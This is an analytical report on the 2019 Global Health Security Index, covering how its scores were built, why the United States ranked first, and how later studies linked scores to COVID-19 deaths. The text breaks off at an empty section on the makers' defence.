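# The 2019 Global Health Security Index and what its record in COVID-19 means for AI safety scorecards

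## What did the 2019 index measure, and how did the United States come first?

The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) ranks 195 countries by their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. In the first edition, published in October 2019, the United States ranked highest, with 83.5 points out of 100. COVID-19 arrived within months, and the United States had far more deaths than one would expect from its score.

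Early in the pandemic, Maizland (2020), in *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*, compared five countries' scores with their responses. Despite ranking first, the United States was struggling to warn the public, distribute testing kits and produce more respirators. South Korea, ranked ninth, was mostly living up to its rank and had tested hundreds of thousands of people for free.

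### Makers, funders and purpose

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit that works against nuclear and biological threats, made the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of *The Economist*'s publisher, collected the data. The Open Philanthropy Project, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation funded the project.

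*Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019), the report of the first results, presents the project as a response to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, which killed at least 10,000 people. After that epidemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) began its Joint External Evaluations, voluntary reviews of how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. By 2019, only about half of the eligible countries had completed one. The GHS Index team wanted figures for every country, whether or not its government cooperated. They also added three subjects missing from the WHO reviews: the general health system, adherence to international norms, and the political and economic setting.

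The index's developers published countries' gaps mainly to push governments and donors to pay for closing them, and they expected later editions to show who had made progress. Cameron and colleagues also wanted each country to know how prepared its neighbours were so that it could "gauge the likelihood that an outbreak could spread", a use closer to forecasting. But Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021), written for the revised second edition, says the index should be treated as an assessment of existing capacities and not as a prediction, because political decisions, the type of disease and chance also affect what an outbreak does to a country.

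### From 140 questions to one score

The GHS Index is a composite index, a single score made by weighting and adding many separate measures, called indicators. A weight is the share of the total score that an indicator or category can contribute. In this report, capacity means what a country has in place before a crisis, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff. Response means what the country does with that capacity once the crisis comes.

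Nearly everything in the 2019 index is capacity in this sense, even in the category called "rapid response", which covers such things as emergency plans, operations centres and the share of people who use the internet. Cameron and colleagues recognised that a country may have a plan but be unable to carry it out. They state as a principle that a country must exercise its capacities for them to work in a crisis, and the index includes several questions about whether it had done so in the past year.

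Researchers answered 140 questions about each country. The answers were combined into 85 subindicators, which were grouped into 34 indicators and then six categories. Most of the qualitative questions allowed only a yes or a no, because the Economist Intelligence Unit wanted different researchers to reach the same answer. For example, researchers recorded whether a country had a national biosafety law and whether it had an agency to enforce that law. A few questions allowed partial scores. On one, a country earned a point for each of three checks it required of people who handle dangerous pathogens (drug tests, background checks and tests of mental fitness). Other questions used quantities, such as doctors or hospital beds per 100,000 people, or the Economist Intelligence Unit's own ratings of political risk.

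The yes-or-no questions made scoring more consistent, but a country could earn full credit for a policy on paper, whether or not it was carried out. The United States scored 100 on "infection control practices and availability of equipment". That indicator covered only whether a country had published a plan for supplies of personal protective equipment and whether its health system tracked infections that patients catch in hospital, not how much equipment was available. Some questions also reflected a judgment about good conduct. For example, a country lost credit if it had restricted travel or trade in the past year because of an outbreak elsewhere.

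A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries then set the weights, based on discussions in London in April 2019. The panel gave the most weight to detection and rapid response, and the least to the risk environment, which covers political stability, social conditions and infrastructure.

| Category | Weight (%) | US score | Points towards US total | Highest score of any country | Average of 195 countries |
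|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3 | 83.1 | 13.5 | 83.1 | 34.8 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2 | 98.2 | 18.9 | 98.2 | 41.9 |
| Rapid response | 19.2 | 79.7 | 15.3 | 91.9 | 38.4 |
| Health system | 16.7 | 73.8 | 12.3 | 73.8 | 26.4 |
| Compliance with international norms | 15.8 | 85.3 | 13.5 | 85.3 | 48.5 |
| Risk environment | 12.8 | 78.2 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 55.0 |
| Overall | 100 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |

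One step in the arithmetic is easy to misread. To put unlike quantities on a common scale, the makers used the formula

normalised score = (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value),

multiplied by 100, where the lowest and highest values are those found among the 195 countries. The country with the lowest value gets 0 and the country with the highest gets 100. The 2019 report describes this as a step applied to the category scores. If that were literally so, the best country in every category would have 100, and the United States, which had the best health-system score in the world, would have 100 there too. It had 73.8.

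Economist Impact explains the scoring more clearly for the revised edition, and its explanation also fits the 2019 figures. The formula is applied to each question separately, before the scores are weighted and added. For example, a country that gets 3 on a 0-to-4 question about the risk of social unrest scores 75. Because no country leads on every question, no country has to reach 100 in a category. In the US profile, the six indicator scores for the health system, multiplied by their printed weights and added, come to 73.9. This matches the published 73.8 apart from rounding, so the total was not rescaled afterwards.

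The index therefore mixes absolute and relative scores. A country scores 100 on a yes-or-no question if it has the thing in question, and 100 on a quantity such as hospital beds if no other country has more.

### How the United States reached 83.5

The United States came first in four of the six categories: prevention, detection, health system and international norms. It came second to the United Kingdom in rapid response and shared nineteenth place in the risk environment. Multiplying each category score by its weight gives

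(83.1 × 0.163) + (98.2 × 0.192) + (79.7 × 0.192) + (73.8 × 0.167) + (85.3 × 0.158) + (78.2 × 0.128) = 83.5.

The United Kingdom followed with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6. The experts' choice of category weights had little effect on the result. With equal weights for all six categories, the United States would have scored 83.05 and the United Kingdom 77.2.

The United States led because of its scores on individual questions, above all those about capacities that most countries lacked altogether. It scored 100 on biosafety (world average 22.8), emergency planning (16.9), and links between health and security authorities (22.6). It also received full marks for its laboratories and epidemiologists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has attributed the first-place ranking to the country's laboratories and scientific staff, its national stockpile of medical supplies, and its plans for distribution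 and communication in an emergency.

The same country profile includes some very low scores. The United States scored 25.3 on healthcare access, below the world average of 38.4. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, a commentary from the first months of the pandemic, reports that it ranked 175th of 195 countries on that indicator. In 2019, Cameron and colleagues had attributed the low score to the lack of a government guarantee of access to care and to high out-of-pocket spending by patients. The United States also scored zero on exercising response plans, which the index's makers had called essential.

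### What a weakness could cost

These marks did little damage because each passed through two weights on its way to the total. Healthcare access made up 18.4 percent of the health-system category, and that category made up 16.7 percent of the index:

0.184 × 0.167 = 0.031, or about 3.1 points out of 100.

A country where nobody could see a doctor would have lost 3.1 points on this indicator. The United States scored 25.3 and lost 2.3 points. It lost slightly more, 2.6 points, for its zero on exercising response plans, an indicator that made up 13.7 percent of a category worth 19.2 percent of the overall score.

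An indicator's weight in the final score depended partly on how many others shared its category. Detection had only four indicators, so each counted heavily. Data sharing between the agencies for human, animal and environmental health made up 21.6 percent of the detection score, which was 19.2 percent of the total. That made it worth about 4.1 points, and the United States received full marks for it. Data sharing therefore counted for a third more than healthcare access in the final score. Doctors asked to rank the two directly would probably not have put data sharing first.

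Social conditions counted for even less. Socio-economic resilience made up 19.0 percent of the risk environment category, which itself made up 12.8 percent of the overall score, so it was worth about 2.4 points out of 100. Public confidence in government (6.2.4) was one of five subindicators under socio-economic resilience, along with literacy, gender equality, poverty levels and local media. The United States scored zero on it, which according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative means confidence was below 25 percent.

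The printed tables give weights for indicators but not subindicators, so the effect of the US zero for public confidence has to be estimated. Socio-economic resilience, the indicator that includes public confidence, was worth 2.4 points of the overall score. If its five subindicators counted equally, the zero lowered the US score by about half a point. Whatever their weights, the zero lowered it by at most 0.6 of a point, because the US scored 75.7 out of 100 for socio-economic resilience and so lost 24.3 percent of the 2.4 points. That loss was small compared with the 5.6 points by which the US led the ranking.

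The United States would still have come first, with a score of 80.9, if it had earned no points for healthcare access or socio-economic resilience, in addition to its actual zero for exercises. If it had instead earned no points for the risk environment, which makes up an eighth of the index, it would have scored 73.5 and come fifth.

In any weighted sum, strength in one area offsets weakness in another, at a rate set by the weights. This does no great harm when the index is used as a list of gaps to fill, because a health minister can read the indicators one by one. It matters more when someone treats the total as a prediction of how an epidemic will go. A weighted sum cannot show that one missing part might disable the others, as when a country has excellent laboratories but a population that does not believe its government.

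Early in 2020, the index team recalculated the scores using only the indicators that seemed most relevant to COVID-19 vulnerability. The United States still scored high, at 76.8, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

### Credit for what governments publish

The makers took all their evidence from public sources: laws, official websites, reports by international bodies, academic work and the press. They did this so that officials would not have to fill in another questionnaire and anyone could check the scores. They also considered openness part of preparedness, because laboratory staff and neighbouring states need to know what a country can do. A country that described its capacities publicly therefore scored higher than one that had the same capacities but did not disclose them.

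Relying on public sources could have a large effect on single questions. One asks whether national laboratories can carry out at least five of ten core diagnostic tests defined by the WHO. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that some countries that probably could do so received a "no" because they had not published the fact. They note that security concerns kept some material in Israel from being published, and that small and poor states often lack the means to put documents online. Public sources also seldom show how things work in practice, such as the average time between the discovery of an emergency and the start of a response. For the United States, the researchers looked at national capacities and left out data on testing and reporting by individual states.

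The project team gave each of the 195 governments two months to suggest corrections to the team's answers to the 96 qualitative questions about its country. It sent the answers through embassies in Washington or missions to the United Nations. Sixteen governments replied, including those of Canada, Italy, Peru and Sierra Leone, but the United States did not. The researchers changed a score only if the government could point to a public document they had missed.

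Cameron and colleagues compared the final scores with other data about the same countries. The strongest correlation, 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, was with the Online Service Index, a United Nations measure of how well governments provide services and communicate with citizens over the internet. They attribute this to the researchers' reliance on public information, since a government committed to publishing online left more evidence to find.

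The scores correlated almost as closely (0.77) with the World Bank's Human Capital Index, which is built from child survival, schooling and health. A state that runs good websites may well run good clinics too, so the earlier figure does not show that the index measured websites. Wealth alone explains the scores less well, since their correlation with income per head was only 0.44. Together with the "no" marks for laboratories that probably could do the tests, these correlations make it likely that part of a country's score reflected its habit of publishing, though they do not show how large that part was.

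### First place among the unprepared

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), the press release of 24 October, leads with the finding that no country was fully prepared. It gives the average score as 40.2 overall and only 51.9 among high-income countries, and it does not mention that the United States came first.

The report opens with the same warning and explains that even a score of 100 would not mean perfect health security. It also lists the countries in order, with the United States first, under a colour key that runs from "most prepared" to "least prepared". The warning and the ranking are compatible, since a country can be better prepared than all the others and still be unready. But the warning applied equally to all 195 countries, while the ranking gave each one its own score and place.

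When the pandemic came, the Nuclear Threat Initiative returned to the warning, saying that neither the score nor the rank meant the United States was adequately prepared. In the same commentary, it still argued that a country ranked first should be well placed to model good practice and help others.

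## Did countries with higher scores have fewer COVID-19 deaths?

Before the pandemic, communicable diseases caused a smaller share of deaths in countries with higher scores. Researchers writing for the PHCC, a public-health group in New Zealand, found that this share was 4.8 percent lower for each 10-point increase in the 2019 score.

COVID-19 was a harder test of the index's predictive validity, meaning how well its scores correlate with the outcomes readers take them to forecast. The first studies, in 2020, found that higher-scoring countries were reporting more COVID-19 deaths. Later studies covered more of the pandemic and used fuller estimates of deaths, and most found that higher-scoring countries had fewer deaths. Researchers still disagree about how much of this link comes from preparedness and how much from wealth.

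### The 2020 studies

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested the expectations that countries with high scores would find their first case sooner and have fewer deaths. They counted reported deaths per million people up to 11 March and up to 1 July 2020. The correlation between score and deaths was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million, contrary to the second expectation.

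Age explained much of this. When Haider and colleagues put the score and the share of people aged 65 and over into the same model, each extra percentage point in that share was associated with 10 percent more deaths, and the score made no measurable difference.

The detection analysis covered the period up to 20 February 2020, when every country's first case traced back to travel from China. By then, 26 countries outside China had reported a case. Countries in the index's top band reported their first case a median of 26 days after 31 December 2019, compared with 30 days for the middle band and 27 for the bottom band. The number of infected travellers likely to have arrived, estimated from flight data, explained most of the differences, and adding the score explained very little more.

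This was a weak test of detection because the regression included only countries that had found a case, so it would have left out a country whose laboratories had missed its first infections. Of the 26 countries included, 13 were in the top band and only two were in the bottom one.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, looked at 36 of the 37 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Using figures for 15 May 2020, they ranked each country on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of cases that had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The correlation between this ranking and the GHS ranking was −0.41, meaning that countries with better GHS ranks tended to have worse pandemic ranks. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands held the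 top three places in the 2019 index but came 32nd, 35th and last in the pandemic ranking.

The recovery data were unreliable, implying that 0.45 percent of British cases had recovered and 124 percent of New Zealand's. Abbey and colleagues conceded that the recovery measure had limited use, but it still made up a quarter of the result. The United States ranked 29th of 36 countries on deaths alone, with 260 deaths per million compared with 768 in Belgium, the worst affected.

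New Zealand came first in their ranking and Australia second. Both are islands that closed their borders, and countries had lost points on the index for recent travel restrictions.

In 2022, Markovic, Salom and colleagues wrote in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19* that most published checks of the index had found that it failed its first real-life test.

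### Missing deaths and older populations

Two features of the early data made high-scoring countries look worse than they were. The first was under-counting. A death enters the official COVID-19 total only if someone diagnoses the patient, records the cause and reports it. Good laboratories and surveillance make this more likely, and they also raise a country's GHS score.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) measured how completely countries reported deaths by dividing each country's reported deaths by an estimate of all its COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. Countries reported 38.7 percent of estimated deaths worldwide, 74.6 percent in high-income countries and 8.8 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. If two countries each lost 1,000 people per million, one with the high-income reporting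 rate would report 746 deaths per million and one with the sub-Saharan rate would report 88. The country with better records would appear to have a death rate more than eight times as high.

Age also distorts the comparison. About 80 percent of COVID-19 deaths were among people aged 60 and over, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. If two countries responded equally well, the one with the older population would still have more deaths.

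Ledesma and colleagues estimated the link between score and deaths three times, using reported deaths, then estimated total deaths, then total deaths adjusted for age, and held income per head constant each time. Each ratio in the table compares the death rates of two countries with the same income per head, one of which scores about a tenth higher, such as 44 against 40. A ratio of 1.09 means the death rate is 9 percent higher in the higher-scoring country. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

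| Deaths used | 100 days after the first reported case | 300 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1.03 (0.93–1.14) | 1.09 (0.98–1.22) |
| Estimated total | 0.93 (0.83–1.04) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |
| Estimated total, age-standardised | 0.84 (0.75–0.95) | 0.90 (0.81–1.00) |

In their text, Ledesma and colleagues give 1.03 and 0.93 as the 300-day ratios for reported and total deaths. Their results table lists those values under day 100 and gives 1.09 and 0.99 for day 300.

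Correcting for unreported deaths and for age each lowered the ratio by about a tenth. At 300 days, the interval for reported deaths runs from 2 percent fewer deaths in the better-prepared country to 22 percent more. Estimated total deaths show no sign of a difference. After adjustment for age, the best estimate is 10 percent fewer deaths, but the interval runs from 19 percent fewer to no difference. The evidence is firmer at 100 days, when the whole interval indicates fewer deaths in the better-prepared country. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that existing capacity helps most at the start, and that vaccination, trust and people's willingness to follow the rules matter more later.

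The corrected figures rely on modelled estimates of total deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Where a country's records are sparse, IHME infers deaths from other facts about the country. If those facts are correlated with preparedness, part of the link could come from the model. As a check, Ledesma and colleagues compared excess mortality (deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years) with reported COVID-19 deaths. The gap between them was smaller in high-scoring countries when they used IHME's estimates, but they found no clear relationship when they used those of the WHO or *The Economist*.

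### The result in Europe changed with the date

The correlation changed sign in one group of countries without any correction for missing deaths or age. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared 2019 scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per head in 20 countries, the larger European Union members and the United Kingdom. These countries had fairly reliable data and roughly similar age structures, so missing deaths and age differences were smaller problems.

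At the end of July 2020, the correlation between scores and deaths was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, as in the other early studies. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation. The correlation then became negative, at −0.55 by July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

Much of the change came from eastern Europe. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had four of the five lowest death rates in July 2020, but were among the five highest a year later. The virus had reached some countries later than others, so an early comparison made those countries look better prepared, even though the delay had little to do with their readiness.

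Goldschmidt lists six early analyses in which high scores were associated with worse outcomes, and dates the correlation found by Haider and colleagues to March 2020, when many countries' epidemics had barely begun. He concludes that there was a rush to judge, or at least to publish. His own series also has limits. It covers only 20 countries, so a difference between western and eastern Europe can produce most of a correlation, and the two regions differ in many ways besides preparedness.

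### Excess deaths in 183 countries

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made the widest comparison. They took IHME's estimates of excess mortality for 2020 and 2021 in 183 countries and adjusted them for age with a comparative mortality ratio (CMR):

CMR = excess deaths in the country / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age in the country).

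The CMR's denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the same rate as Americans of the same age. A country with a CMR of 2 had twice that many excess deaths. The ratios were nearly identical when Ledesma and colleagues used any of 21 other countries as the reference instead of the United States.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between GHS score and excess mortality was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After the adjustment, it was −0.39. With a further adjustment for income per head, a score 5 points higher was associated with a CMR 0.21 lower (interval 0.08 to 0.35). The average CMR across the world's population was 1.79.

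The correlation of −0.39 is moderate. Its square is 0.15, so the score accounts for about 15 percent of the differences in death rates between countries. The GHS Index project says on its website that the study found the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had lower death rates than less prepared ones, but a correlation of this size leaves room for many exceptions.

Several of the researchers had a stake in the answer. They came from Brown University and from two organisations behind the index, the Gates Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell had also co-written the index's reports. The researchers did disclose that the link disappeared when they replaced IHME's excess deaths with estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. They point out that these estimates rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths and so may reintroduce under-counting.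 That is plausible, but the main finding then depends on which model of unrecorded deaths one trusts.

The parts of the index differed widely in how strongly they correlated with age-adjusted excess mortality. The risk environment had the least weight of any category in 2019 but by far the strongest correlation, at −0.59. The correlations were −0.25 for detection and −0.34 for rapid response, the two categories with the most weight. A single measure, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60, much stronger than that of the whole index. The correlation was −0.37 for public confidence in government and almost zero (−0.03) for having an emergency operations centre.

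### Preparedness or wealth?

Rich countries tend to have more effective governments and higher GHS scores, along with many other advantages in an epidemic. In Goldschmidt's European sample, income per head correlated slightly more strongly with excess mortality in July 2021 (−0.71) than the GHS score did (−0.69). He also found that a WHO ranking of health systems from 2000, which put the United States 37th, predicted the share of confirmed cases that ended in death about as well as the index did.

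The economists Omberg and Tabarrok went further in 2022, finding almost no benefit from preparedness.

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the wealth explanation by comparing countries at similar stages of development. They chose 59 countries with unbroken monthly records of deaths from 2015 to 2024, so their estimates relied less on modelling. For each country, they projected the 2015–2019 trend forward and calculated the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded it. This also partly accounts for age differences between countries, because older populations have more expected deaths.

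Across all 59 countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but there was no clear association from 2022 to 2024. Jang and colleagues then split the sample into advanced and emerging economies, which averaged 57.9 and 47.4 on the index. Within each group the association was weaker, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the index is better as an indicator of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among comparable countries.

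Splitting a sample leaves fewer countries and a narrower spread of scores in each group, which makes a real effect harder to detect, so a weaker result within groups does not prove that preparedness made no difference. Ledesma and colleagues (2024) also divided countries into four income groups. For a score 10 percent higher, the age-adjusted death-rate ratio before vaccines was 0.90 in low-income countries, 0.78 in lower-middle-income countries, 0.91 in upper-middle-income countries and 0.87 in high-income countries. All four estimates suggest lower death rates in better-prepared countries, but their intervals all include 1, so they are compatible with a modest benefit at every income level and also with none. Jang and colleagues' sample leans towards richer countries, so it provides little evidence about the poorest, where preparedness might matter most.

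Jang and colleagues treat the score as a measure of capacity before the crisis, but they used the 2021 index, which its makers revised after the pandemic began. A country could have earned points for laboratories or plans it put in place because of COVID-19. Ledesma and colleagues also used the 2021 edition for their main results. But in the 2024 paper they repeated the analysis with the 2019 scores and found largely the same pattern, so the revision probably does not explain their result.

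### The average country and the United States

Countries with higher scores probably had somewhat lower mortality on average in 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for unreported deaths and population age. The early finding that better-prepared countries had more deaths was mostly due to poor data and to counting deaths early in the pandemic. It is much less certain that the capacities measured by the index caused the lower mortality, because wealth and effective government could explain much of it.

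In *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023) defend the general link between preparedness and lower mortality but call the United States a clear outlier. According to Brown University's summary of their paper, the United States had the third-highest age-adjusted mortality, "more than eight times higher than what would have been expected".

That figure is hard to interpret because the summary doesn't define "expected". It cannot mean eight times the normal number of deaths, because the death toll would have been far higher than it was. It is also very unlikely to be a comparison with the whole world. In the 2023 study of 183 countries, the American CMR must be close to 1, because the formula divides the country's excess deaths by its own recorded COVID-19 deaths. The world average was 1.79, and the average for Latin America and the Caribbean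 was 3.28. On that measure, the United States did better than much of the world.

In their abstract, Nuzzo and Ledesma call the United States an outlier among "other highly prepared countries", so the third place and the eightfold gap most likely compare it only with that group. If they used the same ratio as in the 2023 study, the expected value would be about an eighth of the American level, far below the world average. The eightfold gap is best read as a measure of how badly the United States did for a country with its score.

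Other evidence supports the comparison with rich countries, though the gap is much smaller. Jacob Bor and colleagues compared age-adjusted American death rates from all causes with the average of other high-income countries. HealthDay reports that the American rate was 1.28 times the average in 2019, 1.46 times in 2021 and 1.30 times in 2023. Americans were therefore already dying at higher rates before COVID-19, and the pandemic temporarily widened the gap, particularly among younger adults, according to Boston University's *Excess US Deaths Before, During and After the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

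The score left 85 percent of the variation in the 183-country study unexplained, so one country can be an exception without overturning the moderate correlation. But the United States was the exception that mattered most to the index's reputation, because it ranked first. Nuzzo and Ledesma attribute the country's death toll largely to a failure to use the capacities it had, but they caution that this explanation is tentative without a full audit of the government's response.

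## Why did the top rank mislead?

Within a year of publishing the ranking, three of the index's makers tried to explain why the United States had ranked first yet faltered in its response to COVID-19, in the *JAMA* article *Suboptimal US Response to COVID-19 Despite Robust Capabilities and Resources* (Nuzzo, Bell and Cameron, 2020). The GHS Index project gives two reasons in its summary of the article. South Korea and Thailand had similar capacities and used them far more effectively, and the United States had scored badly on a few things that turned out to matter, above all public confidence in government and access to care.

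If the United States had the capacity to respond and did not use it, its score was accurate and the government failed. If the areas where it scored low were decisive, the index had identified the important weaknesses, but the overall score hid them.

### Capacity that went unused, or was never there

Testing is the best evidence that the United States had capacity it didn't use. American laboratories were able to develop their own tests for the virus, but federal restrictions stopped them until 29 February 2020. In its 2021 account of the US failure, the GHS Index project says the restrictions probably let the virus spread undetected. Nuzzo and Ledesma add that patients waited too long for results through much of the pandemic, and that the country was late to expand the genetic testing needed to track new variants. The government also had no national database of school closures while Americans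 were debating whether closures slowed transmission.

Nuzzo and Ledesma also blame politics. At first, Republicans and Democrats largely approved of the health agencies' handling of the pandemic. Support then fell, most sharply among Republicans, and compliance with health advice fell along the same party lines. They do not know whether the public lost faith first or politicians lost interest first. They want Congress to order an audit like the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, because published research contains little about the constraints officials faced.

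In the case of the national stockpile of protective equipment, the United States had earned credit for a capacity that existed mainly on paper, rather than failing to use one it had. The government had not sufficiently replenished the stockpile after the 2009 influenza pandemic, and in early 2020 officials' requests for money to do so were ignored. State spending cuts had also eliminated more than 55,000 jobs at local health departments, a loss that an index of national capacities could easily miss.

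Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021), in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, object to blaming only politicians, since the index was supposed to cover whatever seemed relevant to preparedness. The "unused capacity" explanation can also excuse the score of any country that does worse than expected, unless someone can identify the capacity and what blocked it. The explanation holds for laboratory testing, where both are known and South Korea shows what a country could do with similar means, but it fails for the stockpile.

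### How averaging hid the weaknesses

Nuzzo and Ledesma accept that a missing capacity in one area can hinder the use of others, which a weighted sum cannot show. Kaiser and colleagues mention one alternative, the weighted geometric mean. It multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ,

where each x is a score, each w is its weight and the weights add up to 1. With two equally weighted scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50 and the geometric mean is 30, so a low score does more damage.

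Yet the geometric mean would hardly have changed the American result. Applied to the six US category scores with their 2019 weights, it gives 83.1 instead of 83.5, because strong indicators had already offset weak ones within the categories. Applying it at every level would penalize weaknesses too heavily. The United States scored zero on exercising its response plans, so its overall score would fall to zero, as would that of every other country with a zero anywhere. Whichever formula is used, someone has to judge which weaknesses can disable a country's other capacities.

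Low trust in government, the usual explanation, fits the later part of the pandemic better than the beginning. The GHS Index project argues that it made people less willing to wear masks, stay at home or get vaccinated. But low trust in 2019 cannot explain why federal rules held back laboratories in February 2020, and the health agencies still had broad support in the first months.

Poor access to care is another plausible explanation, because people who fear the bill may put off seeing a doctor and go on infecting others. The United States also ranked 38th of 60 high-income countries for doctors per head and 40th for hospital beds. But neither the *JAMA* summary nor Nuzzo and Ledesma's gives an estimate of how many deaths these shortages caused.

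### Points for open borders

Some indicators may have been wrong for this threat. The clearest example is that the index penalized countries for recent travel and trade restrictions. Kaiser and colleagues note that early border closure was key to eliminating the virus in island states, although the WHO had not regarded it as a key response.

British evidence also shows how much imported infection mattered. *Witness Statement of Richard Horton* (2023), which the editor of *The Lancet* wrote for the country's public inquiry, cites genetic studies that found more than 1,000 separate introductions of the virus into the United Kingdom. Four-fifths of the detectable introductions occurred between 27 February and 30 March 2020, mostly before the lockdown.

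There is still a serious case for the indicator. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, observes in *Module 1 report* (2024) that governments have little incentive to report outbreaks, because they risk economic damage and stigma. If other countries respond to an honest report by banning travellers, the next government may keep quiet. So a travel ban can weaken the warning system everyone relies on, even when it protects the country that imposes it.

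That makes it reasonable for an index of *global* health security to reward restraint in restricting travel, but such restraint should not count toward a score that readers take as a measure of one country's own safety. Giving points for any restriction would not have worked either. The United States barred most foreigners arriving from China early on and still had a severe epidemic. The islands that succeeded closed their borders much more completely.

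A few ill-chosen indicators cannot explain why the United States ranked first. For example, when critics complained about biosafety and biosecurity, the index's developers pointed out that each determined only about 2.6 percent of a country's score. The United States still scored high when the developers did an early recalculation for COVID-19.

Missing indicators were probably a bigger problem. After the experience of 2020, the index's makers wanted to add national testing strategies, medical supply chains and some assessment of national leadership. Hallett identified a similar gap in British planning, which had no test, trace and isolate system that could be scaled up in a pandemic.

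### What the indicators were made to do

In *Preparedness Indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff (2022) asks what the index's makers meant by "health security" and why they wanted to measure it. He thinks people who puzzle over America's first place start from the wrong question.

He traces the answer to the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. In 2005, the WHO revised the International Health Regulations, its binding rules on outbreaks, to require every member state to build "core capacities" for detecting, reporting and containing new diseases. By the 2012 deadline, only a fifth of members had done so, even by their own assessments. After the Ebola epidemic, the United States pledged a billion dollars to help poor countries catch up. The American-led programme that distributed this money worked with the WHO to develop the Joint External Evaluations, and the index took much of its method from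 them. Beth Cameron, who led the index project, had helped launch that programme while working in the Obama White House.

The indicators measured how far each country had come towards a set of capacities that the United States already had and was promoting abroad, so Lakoff finds the country's first place "in a way unsurprising". He also argues that the indicators fitted one scenario, an outbreak like SARS that good technical systems could catch and contain early. COVID-19 spread too fast for that, and managing it became a social and economic problem as much as a technical one. On his reading, the index may have measured health security accurately, but only under its own narrow definition.

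This explains well what the index left out, but it is a weaker excuse for the American result. The United States also failed within the scenario, because its laboratories did not find the first infections quickly, which was their purpose.

### Would better indicators have helped?

Mahajan (2021), in *Casualties of preparedness*, faults the index for treating health security as technical infrastructure for stopping new diseases at borders, with little attention to politics and history. She argues that more indicators and better data would not have fixed the index.

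Mahajan's best example is the political risk measures. Six of the seven covered terrorism, armed conflict, social unrest, control of territory, international tensions and orderly transfers of power. These are standard signs of a fragile state, and they reflect an assumption that epidemics start in unstable poor countries. During the AIDS epidemic, Western commentators predicted coups and civil wars in Africa, but later research did not support the more alarmist claims. Outcomes depended on how well local government and health services worked. Mahajan sees the same pattern in COVID-19, where the countries that did well had capable states and, in most cases, capable leaders.

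Mahajan also doubts that any common template could have identified those countries beforehand. Vietnam, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Rwanda had different incomes, political systems and border policies. Some had learned from earlier epidemics, but others had been through epidemics without learning much, and a yes-or-no question cannot easily distinguish the two. Governments can also raise their scores by publishing plans and joining international agreements. Mahajan says more than half of the indicators concern reporting, publishing and communicating, though she puts the total at 39 and the index has 34. She calls the result "performative visibility". The index's makers conceded in 2020 that indicators like theirs reflect a highly technocratic idea of outbreak prevention.

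Her evidence has weaknesses. She wrote about the first twelve months and largely accepted the mismatch between scores and deaths, before researchers had corrected for unreported deaths and age. The seventh measure of political risk, government effectiveness, is close to the state capacity she emphasises, and it later proved to have a much stronger link with lower mortality than the index as a whole. So at least one thing she cares about can be measured, and giving it more weight would probably have made the index a better guide to the average country.

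The United States is the harder case, and Mahajan's argument is stronger there. The country did fairly well even in the risk environment category, and no indicator covered whether its leaders would listen to their own health officials. But Mahajan identifies the successful countries' strengths after they had succeeded, and she does not show that a careful historical study in 2019 would have foreseen this problem either.

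Kaiser and colleagues question composite indices more generally. Each step, from defining preparedness to choosing and weighting the indicators, involves judgment and adds uncertainty, yet policymakers receive a single score or rank with no margin of error. For an imminent crisis, Kaiser and colleagues prefer simple rules, chiefly to recognise the threat and act early. In their data on government measures, countries with the most deaths per head tended to wait longer before closing schools or restricting gatherings.

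Like Mahajan, Kaiser and colleagues used early figures, theirs from June 2020. Their rule, "act early", also has a different purpose from the index. A government can follow the rule in an emergency, but can't use it to check whether it has the laboratories and staff to act. Kaiser and colleagues accept that an index could still help with long-term planning, so their objection is narrower than their title suggests.

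### The makers' defence

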